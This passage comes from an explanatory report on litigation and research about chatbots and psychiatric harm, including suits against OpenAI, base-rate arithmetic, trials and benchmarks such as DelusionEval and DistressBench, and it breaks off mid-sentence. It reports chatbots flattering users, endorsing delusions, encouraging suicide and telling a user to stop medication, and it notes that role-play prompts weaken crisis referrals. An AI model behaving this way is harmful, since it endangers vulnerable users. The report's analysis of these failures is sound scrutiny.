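Most of the litigation now concerns OpenAI. On November 6, 2025, lawyers filed seven suits against it in California, four of them over deaths. In February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court combined these with the Raine case, the suit by Adams's estate and three others in a coordinated proceeding, JCCP 5431. One judge manages the preparation of all twelve cases. OpenAI supported coordination, but the Raines and Adams's estate opposed it. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) describes coordination as a sign that these cases have grown into large-scale product litigation. They have grown in number, but coordination is an administrative step, and the judge who ordered it did not assess the merits of any claim.

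The proceeding is still at an early stage. In August 2026 its new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By then Microsoft was also a defendant.

On April 13, 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the federal suit by Soelberg's estate. He reasoned that whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it did so in a way that caused Soelberg's suicide. He also doubted that the state case would settle the federal one, Courthouse News reported. He decided only that both suits could continue and made no finding about what caused either death.

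Recent lawsuits involve people with very different medical histories. A man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT worsened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15, had no history of mental illness, according to his family's lawyers, Tech Justice Law (2026), who also say that a police investigation found no emotional or family cause. They allege that ChatGPT persuaded him over three months of philosophical conversation that life is suffering. If the evidence supports their account, OpenAI will find it harder to point to earlier risk factors than it has in the Raine case. But teenagers can hide suicidal thoughts from their families, so the lack of a recorded history doesn't prove that nothing was wrong.

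State governments have brought a different kind of case. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on October 14. Oregon has also sued over chatbots. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the eight states mainly accuse the company of falsely claiming that its products were safe, especially for children. Their examples include encouragement of suicide, violence and delusions, as well as dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says that it has built strong protections for different age groups and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules.

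The states' cases may be easier to prove than the families'. A state that sues over deceptive marketing usually has to show that the company misled consumers, not that its product caused a particular death. A win for the states would therefore be stronger evidence about OpenAI's advertising than about the causes of suicide. The states also coordinated their eight suits, hired the same lawyers and used long passages of identical text, so the suits are not independent assessments.

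Google is also being sued over its own chatbot, Gemini. A North Carolina couple allege that the company negligently put Gemini on school-issued laptops, and that the chatbot drew their healthy 13-year-old daughter into an obsession and "coached" her in planning suicide. The suit moved to a federal court in California in November 2026, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*. If a school provided the chatbot, the user may not have sought it out, which would make it harder to argue that she turned to it because she was already unwell.

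As of early December 2026, public reports show no verdict in any of these cases and no ruling on whether a chatbot caused a suicide or a psychiatric illness. A trial in California would be the first real test of these claims, and a jury might see complete transcripts instead of the passages each side has chosen to quote. The lawyers who sought to coordinate the cases expected to question at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses.

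## How far psychiatric harm can be attributed to chatbots

To learn how much psychiatric harm chatbots cause among all their users, researchers have to estimate how many of those users would have become psychotic or suicidal anyway. The best-known figures don't include such an estimate. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* notes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million, so the percentages come to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

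### What OpenAI counted

OpenAI counted people whose messages look like signs of a crisis, whatever the cause. The 0.07% would therefore include someone who has had schizophrenia for ten years and writes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts, even if ChatGPT's reply calms him, but would miss someone ChatGPT has driven to despair if their messages don't show it. To treat any part of the 0.07% as harm from ChatGPT, we would need to know how many similar people show such signs in a week without using it, and OpenAI doesn't give that figure.

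We also can't work out from a weekly figure how many people show these signs in a year. The total could range from 560,000, if the same users show them every week, to about 29 million, if different users show them each week. OpenAI adds that some users fall into more than one category, so the percentages can't be summed, and that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

Then there are false alarms. OpenAI compares its task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose a detector catches 99% of the users who have a condition (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99.9% of those who don't (its specificity). Among a million users, the result would be:

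| | Have the condition | Do not have it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All users | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
| Users the detector flags | 99 | about 1,000 | about 1,099 |

share of alarms that are right = 99 / 1,099 ≈ 9%

The detector very rarely flags a healthy user, but healthy users outnumber sick ones 10,000 to one. With a specificity of 99.94%, it would flag about 0.07% of users, the same share that OpenAI reported, and six out of seven of those flagged would be healthy.

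OpenAI's estimate may be more reliable than the table suggests. The company may have corrected for false alarms, and it gives the rate of one in 10,000 only as an illustration. If one user in 1,000 had the condition, about half the users flagged by the detector in the table would have it. But OpenAI's post doesn't give the sensitivity or specificity of its own detector, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 560,000 really showed signs of psychosis or mania.

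### How many suicides to expect if chatbots had no effect

The latest global suicide estimates from the World Health Organization (WHO) are for 2021, when about 727,000 people took their own lives, according to WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026). The rate was 8.9 per 100,000 people after adjustment for age, as the International Association for Suicide Prevention reported in IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025). If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users died by suicide at that rate, the number of deaths would be

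800,000,000 × 8.9 / 100,000 ≈ 71,000 a year

or nearly 1,400 a week, even if no chatbot had ever affected anyone.

This calculation assumes that the same 800 million people use ChatGPT all year and that their suicide rate matches the world average, which it probably doesn't. Young children seldom use ChatGPT and seldom die by suicide, so leaving them out would raise the figure. Users' sex and region also matter. The unadjusted rate is 12.4 per 100,000 for men and 5.9 for women, and it is 7.3 in WHO's African region but 12.4 in its European region. Users with the African rate would have about 58,000 suicides a year, and users with the European rate about 99,000. The rates are uncertain too. WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use* explains that WHO had to rely on modelling for countries that account for about 61% of the world's suicides. Many suicides are also officially recorded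 as accidents or deaths of unknown cause.

Because so many suicides are expected among users anyway, the use of ChatGPT by someone who died is, on its own, almost no evidence about why they died. But a lot of harm could also go unnoticed. If chatbots raised their users' suicide rate by just 1%, they would cause about 700 extra deaths a year, far more than the known lawsuits describe, and nobody could detect the increase in WHO's figures. A 1% reduction, which would save about 700 lives a year, would also be undetectable.

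### Why known cases can mislead

A case becomes known only if someone reports it. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 reports, 95 from users themselves and 90 from people describing someone else. Grandiose beliefs appear in 46% of the second-hand reports but only 20% of the first-hand ones, while compulsive chatbot use appears in 4% of the second-hand reports and 21% of the first-hand ones. Perhaps users notice their compulsive use but don't recognise their beliefs as grandiose, or perhaps relatives mostly report the people who are most ill. Either way, the apparent pattern of harm depends on who reports it. The reports would also miss people whom a chatbot talked out of a delusion, because they would have had no reason to report anything.

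Illness can also lead to chatbot use, which is known as reverse causation. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* points out that people with emerging psychosis or loneliness may seek out a chatbot for company. Researchers can look for this by questioning the same people twice. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, then followed up about a year later. Sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower well-being, apparently because these users spent less time with other people. But someone who is slowly becoming depressed may withdraw from friends, keep talking to a chatbot and feel worse a year later, even if the chatbot had no effect. Only 439 people answered the second survey, and although the researchers applied a statistical correction for this, they couldn't know how the other 743 were doing.

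Confounding occurs when a third factor causes both the chatbot use and the illness. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) lists the case of a 41-year-old man who developed delusions of persecution and grandeur about AI after using it heavily at work. He was also taking anabolic or hormone supplements and hardly sleeping, and drugs had made him psychotic before. The supplements might explain both his long hours at work and his delusions.

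Lack of sleep is harder to account for. If a man can't sleep because of a drug and spends the night talking to a chatbot, researchers should adjust for his sleeplessness, because it could explain both the conversation and a psychosis that follows. But if the conversation kept him awake, the lost sleep is part of how the chatbot harmed him, and adjusting for it would hide some of the harm. Twenty-nine of the 185 reports mention lost sleep, but the count doesn't show whether the sleeplessness or the chatbot use came first.

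Researchers also need a fair comparison group, which is difficult to find. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied the social media posts of people who used companion chatbots such as Replika, using quasi-experiments, which compare groups without random assignment. Companion use was associated with more language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts, but also with more expressions of grief and more attention to other people. Bereavement could produce much of this pattern. Someone whose husband has just died may download Replika and also write about grief and loneliness, while a non-user with a similar history of posts may have suffered no such loss.

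### Whether a chatbot caused an illness, hastened it or made it worse

Suppose a woman has her first psychotic episode at 22 after weeks of talking to a chatbot. Without the chatbot, she might have stayed well all her life, or she might have had the same episode at 25. She might also have become ill at 22 anyway but recovered in two weeks instead of three months. The chatbot harmed her in all three cases, but only in the first would she never have become ill without it.

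*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects to the phrase "AI-induced psychosis" because it suggests that a chatbot can produce the illness by itself. The paper argues that we might expect many more cases if chatbots could do that, and that psychiatrists don't speak of "job loss psychosis" either. The small number of cases is a good reason to doubt that chatbots often make healthy people psychotic, but a much weaker reason to think they never do, since a few thousand extra patients spread across the world's hospitals would be easy to miss. A patient's predisposition also doesn't rule out the chatbot as a cause, just as a peanut causes an allergic person's reaction even though most people can eat peanuts safely.

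If chatbots only hasten illness, the statistics could be confusing. Suppose chatbots brought some people's first episodes forward by a year. Hospitals would see more first episodes than usual in the year chatbots became popular, then a return to the old rate, even though chatbots had become no safer and had made nobody ill who would otherwise have stayed well. With suicide, there can be no difference between hastening a death and causing a suicide that would never otherwise have happened. A suicidal crisis may pass, so someone whose death seems to have been hastened by a week might otherwise have lived for decades.

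The case that chatbots worsen existing psychiatric illness is stronger than the case that they cause new illness. In the Vanderbilt records, raters mostly judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms. *Lost in Delusion* also lists a mother's report that a chatbot told her son, who was already delusional, to stop taking his prescribed medication and that his parents were dangerous. If she is right, the chatbot could have done him serious harm without having started his illness. However, Augustin and colleagues note that most published cases include no structured psychiatric assessment or long-term follow-up, and they conclude that none has established that a chatbot caused a delusion.

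### The four-week ChatGPT trial

Random assignment removes most of these problems because it makes the groups alike, on average, in everything except what the researchers assign. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person one of three chatbots (text, neutral voice or more expressive voice) and one of three kinds of topic (personal, non-personal or the person's own choice), which made nine conditions.

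The researchers did not assign how long people talked to the chatbot, and some averaged one minute a day while others averaged almost 28. By the end, those who talked longer were lonelier, socialised less with other people, and showed more emotional dependence on the chatbot and more compulsive use. The analysis adjusted for initial loneliness, so the explanation can't simply be that heavy users started out lonelier. But events during the four weeks could have affected both loneliness and use. If a participant's partner left in the second week, for example, the breakup might have made the participant lonelier and led them to talk to ChatGPT more. The correlation therefore doesn't justify the paper's use of "impacts" in a heading about daily use and loneliness.

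The comparisons between assigned conditions are better evidence, though the differences were small. With time held constant, people assigned either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than people assigned text. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but less dependent. However, the assignment also affected how long people talked. Those with the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for text. Adjusting for time can therefore bring back the bias that randomisation was meant to remove.

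Every participant in Fang and colleagues' trial used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly on average, but they acknowledge that holidays or the time of year could account for both changes. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) finds relatively little research that estimates the effect of using chatbots on mental health compared with not using them at all.

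### Trials of companions and advice

One trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), did include people without a chatbot, assigning participants either to chat with Replika or to play word games for three weeks. Replika had no overall effect on participants' loneliness or relationships, according to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), and four weeks after the trial the word games had proved more habit-forming. With 183 participants, the trial could easily have missed a small effect.

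The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, took part in a much larger experiment on whether a chatbot that tries to befriend people harms them. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal calculations of a freely available LLM to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm and personal. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to have short conversations with these versions every weekday for four weeks.

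The friendlier versions made people more attached. Participants who used them were six points sadder, on a 100-point scale, when the week's conversations ended than those who used the colder versions, and their intention to seek AI companionship in future was about six points higher. Yet friendliness had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. For emotional health, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations, so any average effect must have been tiny.

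Kirk and colleagues also report a "number needed to harm" of 23. For every 23 people who used a friendlier version of the chatbot instead of a colder one, one more person came to want it more while liking it less. The number was 11 when comparing friendlier versions on emotional topics with colder versions on political ones. "Harm" is too strong a word for this result, which is a pattern in people's ratings over four weeks and not a diagnosis of addiction. The result is still a reason to run longer trials, because moderately friendly versions produced the most attachment and typical models released in 2025 were close to that level of friendliness.

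The topic of conversation affected emotional health slightly more than the chatbot's friendliness did. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month 0.06 standard deviations worse off than those who debated politics. To see whether the emotional conversations had done harm, the researchers compared both groups with another 1,506 people who had talked to the chatbot only once. The emotional group did about as well as these people, while the political group did better. This suggests, but only tentatively, that the emotional group missed a benefit rather than suffered harm, because the researchers had not randomly assigned people between the two studies.

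In a further trial by the institute, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people had one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. They discussed their health, career or relationships or, in the control group, hobbies. About 75% of those who discussed a personal problem later said they had followed the advice, but two to three weeks after the conversation they were no better or worse off than the control group. The trial was deliberately safer than ordinary use. A filter removed potentially harmful replies, which would otherwise have reached 22 participants, and for ethical reasons the team did not study intensive use or people in crisis.

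These trials are reassuring about the average user over a few weeks, but they can't rule out rare, serious harm. Participants in the month-long trial had a button for reporting harm and used it only to report technical faults. But by a standard rule of thumb, seeing no cases among n people is compatible with a true rate of up to 3/n. For 2,000 people that is 0.15%, which would be 1.2 million out of 800 million users.

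### Evidence that chatbots can help

Chatbots may also prevent harm, which counts towards their net effect on mental health. The best-known evidence of benefit concerns Therabot, a therapy chatbot developed at Dartmouth College. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) reports a trial with 210 adults who had depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Half used Therabot for four weeks and the rest went on a waiting list. Among Therabot users, symptoms fell by an average of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for concerns about weight and body image, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025).

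These percentages describe how much the Therabot users improved, and some of them would have improved without it. People tend to join a trial when they feel especially bad, and many then recover somewhat whatever they do. The Therabot group improved significantly more than people on the waiting list, so the benefit was probably real, but it was smaller than 51% suggests if those on the waiting list improved too. A waiting list also can't show whether the therapy mattered or whether any friendly daily conversation would have helped. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that can separate the two, with 185 adults assigned to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or questionnaires alone. But with about 60 people in each group, only fairly large differences would show up clearly.

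Other trials have also found benefits. A review of 14 studies, *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, found consistent short-term reductions in depressive symptoms and mixed results for anxiety. Some of these chatbots, such as Woebot, followed scripts, so their results are only indirect evidence about LLMs. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week trial of Flourish, a well-being app, at American colleges. Loneliness fell over the semester even among students without the app, which is the kind of drift that Fang and colleagues couldn't rule out, but it fell more steeply among students who had the app.

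Therabot's results can't be assumed to hold for ChatGPT. Therabot's staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, whereas nobody monitors most conversations with a general chatbot. Michael Heinz, the first author of the trial's paper, said that no such system was ready to work unsupervised in mental health. By July 2026 further trials were finishing or about to start, and Heinz and his colleague Nicholas Jacobson had founded a company to bring Therabot to the public, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). The company gives them a financial interest in the results, so trials by other teams would be valuable.

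A good net effect would not excuse avoidable harm. If a chatbot prevented 700 suicides a year and caused 700 others, the total number of suicides would not change, but its maker should still try to prevent the deaths it causes.

### Studies that could settle the question

Researchers can't ethically try to induce delusions, but they can test whether removing a suspected cause helps. They could recruit heavy users and pay a randomly chosen half to use chatbots less. This would randomize a reduction in chatbot use, whereas Fang and colleagues let participants decide how much to use them. The trial would need careful monitoring because some people may rely on a chatbot for support.

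For suicide, the trials would have to be enormous. Suppose a company wants to know whether a new safeguard reduces suicides by 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this in a year, it would need roughly

users per group ≈ 16 / (suicide rate × reduction²) = 16 / (0.000089 × 0.1²) ≈ 18 million

No university could recruit 36 million people for a trial, but that is less than 5% of a chatbot's 800 million users. The company could introduce the safeguard in stages, choosing at random who gets it first, so that everyone eventually receives it. It would also need access to death records, because it can't tell from an unused account whether the user has died or switched to a rival. Psychiatric emergencies are more common than suicides, so trials that measured emergencies could be smaller.

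*Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* calls for long-term studies and population surveys of psychosis linked to chatbots. With patients' consent, researchers could combine chatbot and hospital records and compare each patient's use in the week before an admission with their use a few months earlier. This would control for anything that stays constant, such as genes or childhood experiences, but not for reverse causation. Someone who is becoming manic may sleep less and type more, so researchers would also have to read the conversations to see whether the symptoms began before the heavier use.

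Sudden changes to a chatbot can also help test whether it causes psychiatric harm. For a few days in April 2025, people who used GPT-4o received an unusually flattering version that they hadn't asked for. If flattery brings on crises, psychiatric emergencies should have risen more among ChatGPT users in those days than among users of rival chatbots. Such a rise would be strong evidence of harm, but its absence would be weaker evidence against it, since a delusion may take longer than a few days to develop.

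All of these studies except the first depend on data that only the companies hold, such as when each user talked to the chatbot, which model replied and whether a safeguard intervened. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI whom Raicu quotes, warns that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them, so outside researchers would need to work with the data themselves. Sharing conversations raises serious privacy problems, but some useful figures would reveal nothing about any individual. OpenAI could start by publishing how often its detector is wrong and how many different people it flags in a year.

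## Whether newer models and safeguards have reduced the harm

Many of the best-documented cases of delusion and suicide involved GPT-4o or older models. Companies have since retrained their models and added safeguards, and newer models respond better to people in distress on most tests. The improvement is smaller than some headline figures suggest, and tests of a chatbot's replies can't show whether fewer users come to harm.

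### Where each safeguard can fail

The most direct safeguard is retraining. OpenAI had clinicians write ideal replies to messages about mental health and rate different models' replies, and it used such guidance in post-training. But a later model can lose what an earlier one learned. Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 had become worse in some respects at discussing suicide and self-harm. It largely fixed this by changing the model's standing instructions on its own site, claude.ai, but those instructions don't apply when people use the model through another company's app.

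Other safeguards use software to detect distress, but that software may react to the wrong signs. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm in which clinicians had written the user's messages. Claude Fable 5 returned a blank final reply in 34% of attempts at conversations with an escalating, agitated user, but in less than 1% of attempts at conversations about planning a suicide. A filter was evidently blocking replies, but the researchers couldn't tell whether it belonged to Anthropic or to the service they used to access the model. Users of Anthropic's own app may therefore not encounter it.

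When a company detects that a user is distressed, it can move the conversation to another model, but this helps only if that model handles distress better. OpenAI used to send such conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying. On the company's mental health test, the reasoning version of GPT-5 gave acceptable replies 47% of the time, compared with 25% for the default model of August 2025. In October, OpenAI retrained the default model, which then scored 94%, and began sending many distressed users to it.

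A company can also have people review conversations. In August 2025 OpenAI said that its staff reviewed those in which users seemed to be planning to hurt others, and might alert the police. It did not refer cases of self-harm to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

Break reminders are easy to dismiss and may help as little as the warning banner about sycophancy did. They also don't change what the chatbot writes after the break.

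Age checks fail when a child enters a false birth date, or when software that guesses ages from conversations guesses wrong. Parental controls work only if a parent knows about the account and the child doesn't open another. Sewell Setzer's parents did not know what he was using his app for. Even when the chatbot has the user's correct age, this helps only if it responds suitably. In DistressBench, models scored almost the same with users under 18 as with adults, but the test didn't examine whether the advice suited a child.

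The last safeguard is crisis referral, directing the user to a helpline or a professional. Benson, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Please Reach Out*, sent eight models 840 short messages based on standard questionnaires for depression and anxiety. When a message implied suicidal thoughts, nearly every reply included a referral. Across all the messages, however, half of the models rarely gave a helpline. Those that did tended to put it late, on average two-thirds of the way through the reply. When Google's Gemma-3-12B gave a helpline, it came after an average of 885 words.

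Role-play weakened this safeguard most. When Benson and colleagues told the models to play popular characters from Character.AI, referrals fell by more than half for most models, and they fell significantly even after the most severe messages. A sad message during role-play may be part of the story, but a teenager who confides in a character may also be sincere.

### OpenAI's claim of 65 to 80% fewer undesired replies

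OpenAI estimated that, compared with the August 15 version of GPT-5, its October 2025 update reduced undesired replies by 65% in difficult conversations about psychosis and mania, by 65% in those about suicide and self-harm, and by about 80% in those about emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI counted a reply as undesired if it did not fully comply with the company's "taxonomies", detailed guides to good and bad replies that OpenAI wrote and outside experts reviewed. A reply that omitted one recommended step could therefore count the same as one that endorsed a delusion.

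OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates for real conversations. A 65% fall could be from 10% of replies to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%.

Psychiatrists and psychologists also judged more than 1,800 replies to especially difficult messages. They found that the newer model gave 39% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o about psychosis and other severe symptoms, 42% fewer about emotional reliance and 52% fewer about suicide and self-harm. These reductions are smaller than the reductions of 65 to 80%, but the two sets of figures use different conversations and a different older model, so they don't contradict each other.

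The clinicians agreed with one another on 71 to 77% of the replies. If they had called half of the replies undesirable, they would have agreed 50% of the time by chance, so their actual agreement was about midway between chance and perfect agreement. Such disagreement usually makes a real difference between two models harder to detect rather than creating a false one, so the improvement is probably real. But the disagreement also means that a score of 94% measures compliance with OpenAI's guides, and many clinicians would reach a different verdict.

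The choice of test cases probably exaggerates the rise from 25% to 94%. OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). A new model will tend to look better on its predecessor's worst cases, even if it does equally badly on other cases. The next default model, GPT-5.1 Instant, also lost some of the gain. OpenAI reported that it scored 88% on the mental health test and 95% on emotional reliance, down from 99%.

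### Replaying real conversations to new models

In *DelusionEval*, an independent test, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) returned to the chat logs of people who had been through delusional spirals. They selected 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages from 18 users. At each of the user's messages, a new model received the original conversation up to that point and wrote one reply, which another LLM scored for the behaviour being tested. The researchers then discarded the reply and continued from the original transcript.

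The share of delusional replies fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o to 15.6% with GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. Endorsing a delusion, the most dangerous of the four behaviours in this category, fell from 36.7% of replies to 1.2%. Much of what remained was mystical talk, which still appeared in 41% of GPT-5.4's replies to the excerpts chosen for that behaviour.

Other companies' models varied widely:

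| Model | Replies that endorse a delusion | Replies that discourage self-harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.2% | 69.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 70.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9% | 52.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 47.7% | 20.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 5.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 37.4% |

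Neither size nor release date reliably predicts the results. GPT-4o was newer than GPT-4 Turbo but endorsed delusions twice as often, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than a smaller Gemini model. Extra reasoning before each reply made little difference. Progress evidently depends on what a company trains for, so more capable models won't automatically be safer. A low score in the first column doesn't make a model safe either. The small model Qwen3.5-9B seldom endorsed delusions but hardly ever discouraged self-harm.

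### Why the original transcripts make a misleading baseline

In the original transcripts, 86.2% of the chatbots' replies were delusional, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4. About half of that 71-percentage-point difference appeared without any newer model. When Moore and colleagues ran GPT-4o again on the same excerpts, it scored 50.3%, although it had written most of the original replies.

Selection explains at least part of this. Suppose a chatbot endorses a delusion in half of its replies, at random, and a researcher keeps only the excerpts in which it did so nine times out of ten. If the researcher runs the same chatbot again, the rate will fall to about five out of ten, even though the chatbot hasn't changed. The originals may also have been worse because ChatGPT had stored notes about these users, or because some of them used a more flattering version of GPT-4o than the one tested.

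The fairer comparison is between the two reruns, 50.3% and 15.6%. Even this may slightly favour GPT-5.4, because the excerpts come from conversations in which mostly older models went wrong. Conversations in which GPT-5.4 would go wrong might look quite different, and a collection made before its release could include few of them.

### What scoring single replies misses

In a delusional spiral, the user's and chatbot's messages reinforce each other, but DelusionEval stops after each reply, so it doesn't test how a new model's replies would affect the rest of the conversation. GPT-5.4 may have to answer a message that the user wrote only because GPT-4o had been encouraging them for an hour. This could make new models look worse than they are, because the user might never have gone so far if they had talked to GPT-5.4 from the start. The test could also make new models look better than they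 are, because a model that concedes a little in each reply never has to continue from its own concessions. Mehta and colleagues found that a chatbot's earlier delusional messages were the strongest influence on its later ones.

To test the effect of a longer history, Moore and colleagues placed another 350 earlier messages before the excerpt, and GPT-5.4's rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Not every failure is dangerous, since the score covers every turn of an excerpt, including some where repeating the advice might be unnatural. The two figures also come from somewhat different sets of conversations, because many conversations didn't have 350 earlier messages to add. Only six users supplied the excerpts on this behaviour. But a separate analysis that accounted for how often the behaviour had already appeared in the conversation still linked each extra 100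 messages to about four points more delusional content and about four points less discouragement of harm.

This seems to conflict with OpenAI's estimate that its October 2025 models stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations, but OpenAI's published comparison concerned users who asked for instructions for suicide or self-harm. GPT-5.4 also did well by that standard in DelusionEval, where it never facilitated self-harm. A chatbot can refuse every time to describe a method without ever trying to talk the user out of suicide or self-harm.

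In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from an invented user who moved from stress and odd experiences to psychotic ideas. Each model continued from its own earlier replies. Claude Haiku 4.5 described the problem in clinical terms on day 3 and immediately advised the user to stop talking to it. GPT-4o didn't describe the problem that way until day 22, and four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, never did. GPT-5.1 Instant first did so on day 7, but it kept offering its own help and never suggested a break from the chatbot.

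Responding earlier is not always better. Sterna and colleagues consider Claude Haiku 4.5's response premature, and a stressed person sent away on day 3 may turn to a more agreeable chatbot. The test also included only one conversation per model, and because the user's messages were fixed in advance, it shows how chatbots respond to a user but not how their replies affect that user.

### Results for the newest models

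Results for models released since August 2026 come largely from their makers. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests from real users and hired testers, including some that are dangerous only because of their context. It also says the model applies its limits for users under 18 more consistently. Anthropic called the safety results for Claude Mythos 5.1 mixed compared with those for Mythos 5.

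DistressBench, published in October 2026, is the broadest independent comparison, though it doesn't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Clinicians wrote criteria for a good final reply to each conversation, and three LLMs checked the models' replies against them. The median model met 71% of the weighted criteria, and the best, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, met 88%. Models almost always avoided harmful content and moralising, but the median model met only 46% of the criteria for calming the situation.

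Newer versions did not always score better on DistressBench. Claude Fable 5.1 outscored Fable 5 overall, but only because it returned fewer blank replies. On the conversations that both answered, it scored 72.6% and Fable 5 scored 74.9%. Muse Spark 1.3 also scored below version 1.2. Longer replies meet more criteria, and version 1.2 typically wrote 747 words, so length may explain most of that gap. Benson and colleagues worry that long replies overwhelm people in distress and make the helpline harder to notice. Training a model to score well on the benchmark might make that problem worse.

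Rein and colleagues also found that in 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it left out some help that the clinicians had asked for. These omissions were usually partial. When they examined 200 of these conversations, the model had still directed the user to human help at some point in 94.5% of them, often in general terms where the clinicians wanted a particular service, and had offered no human help in the other 5.5%.

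### From better replies to less harm

Fewer bad replies per conversation need not mean proportionally fewer bad replies in total. The number of people using ChatGPT each week grew by half within a year of the October 2025 update. If their habits stayed the same and the rate of undesired replies fell by 65%, then

new number of undesired replies = 1.5 × 0.35 ≈ 53% of the old number

so the total would fall by 47%.

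The effect on harm could be larger or smaller than that. A bad reply probably doesn't harm most users, so much of the harm may come from a few very long conversations, where the safeguards seem weakest. People who want agreement can leave a stricter chatbot for a more compliant one. The first company's figures would then improve, but those users would be no better off. Some people will become ill whatever the chatbot writes, as Ms. A's relapse on GPT-5 suggests. Only data on users' health could show whether an update prevented any psychiatric emergencies.

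New laws will produce some public data, though not of that kind. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), or SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Companies must also make clear that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break, and they must take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexual images or urging these users into sexual conduct. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires a protocol for identifying suicidal thoughts and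 regular reminders for users of any age, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. From July 2027, companies must tell California each year how many crisis referrals they made. California's law requires them to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts but doesn't suggest any, as the Daily Journal points out. A rise in referrals could mean that more users are in danger, that the software has become better at detecting them, or that more people use the chatbot.

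## When people accept a chatbot's wrong answer

Few users will have a psychiatric crisis, but anyone who uses a chatbot regularly will get some wrong answers. Over-reliance means accepting a chatbot's output when it is wrong or when the user's own judgment would be better. It can happen to healthy people who are not attached to the chatbot, and researchers can study it safely by randomly giving people right or wrong advice.

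### Why a better chatbot can leave more errors unnoticed

A user who gets an answer has to decide whether to check it. If she only wants to save time, checking pays when

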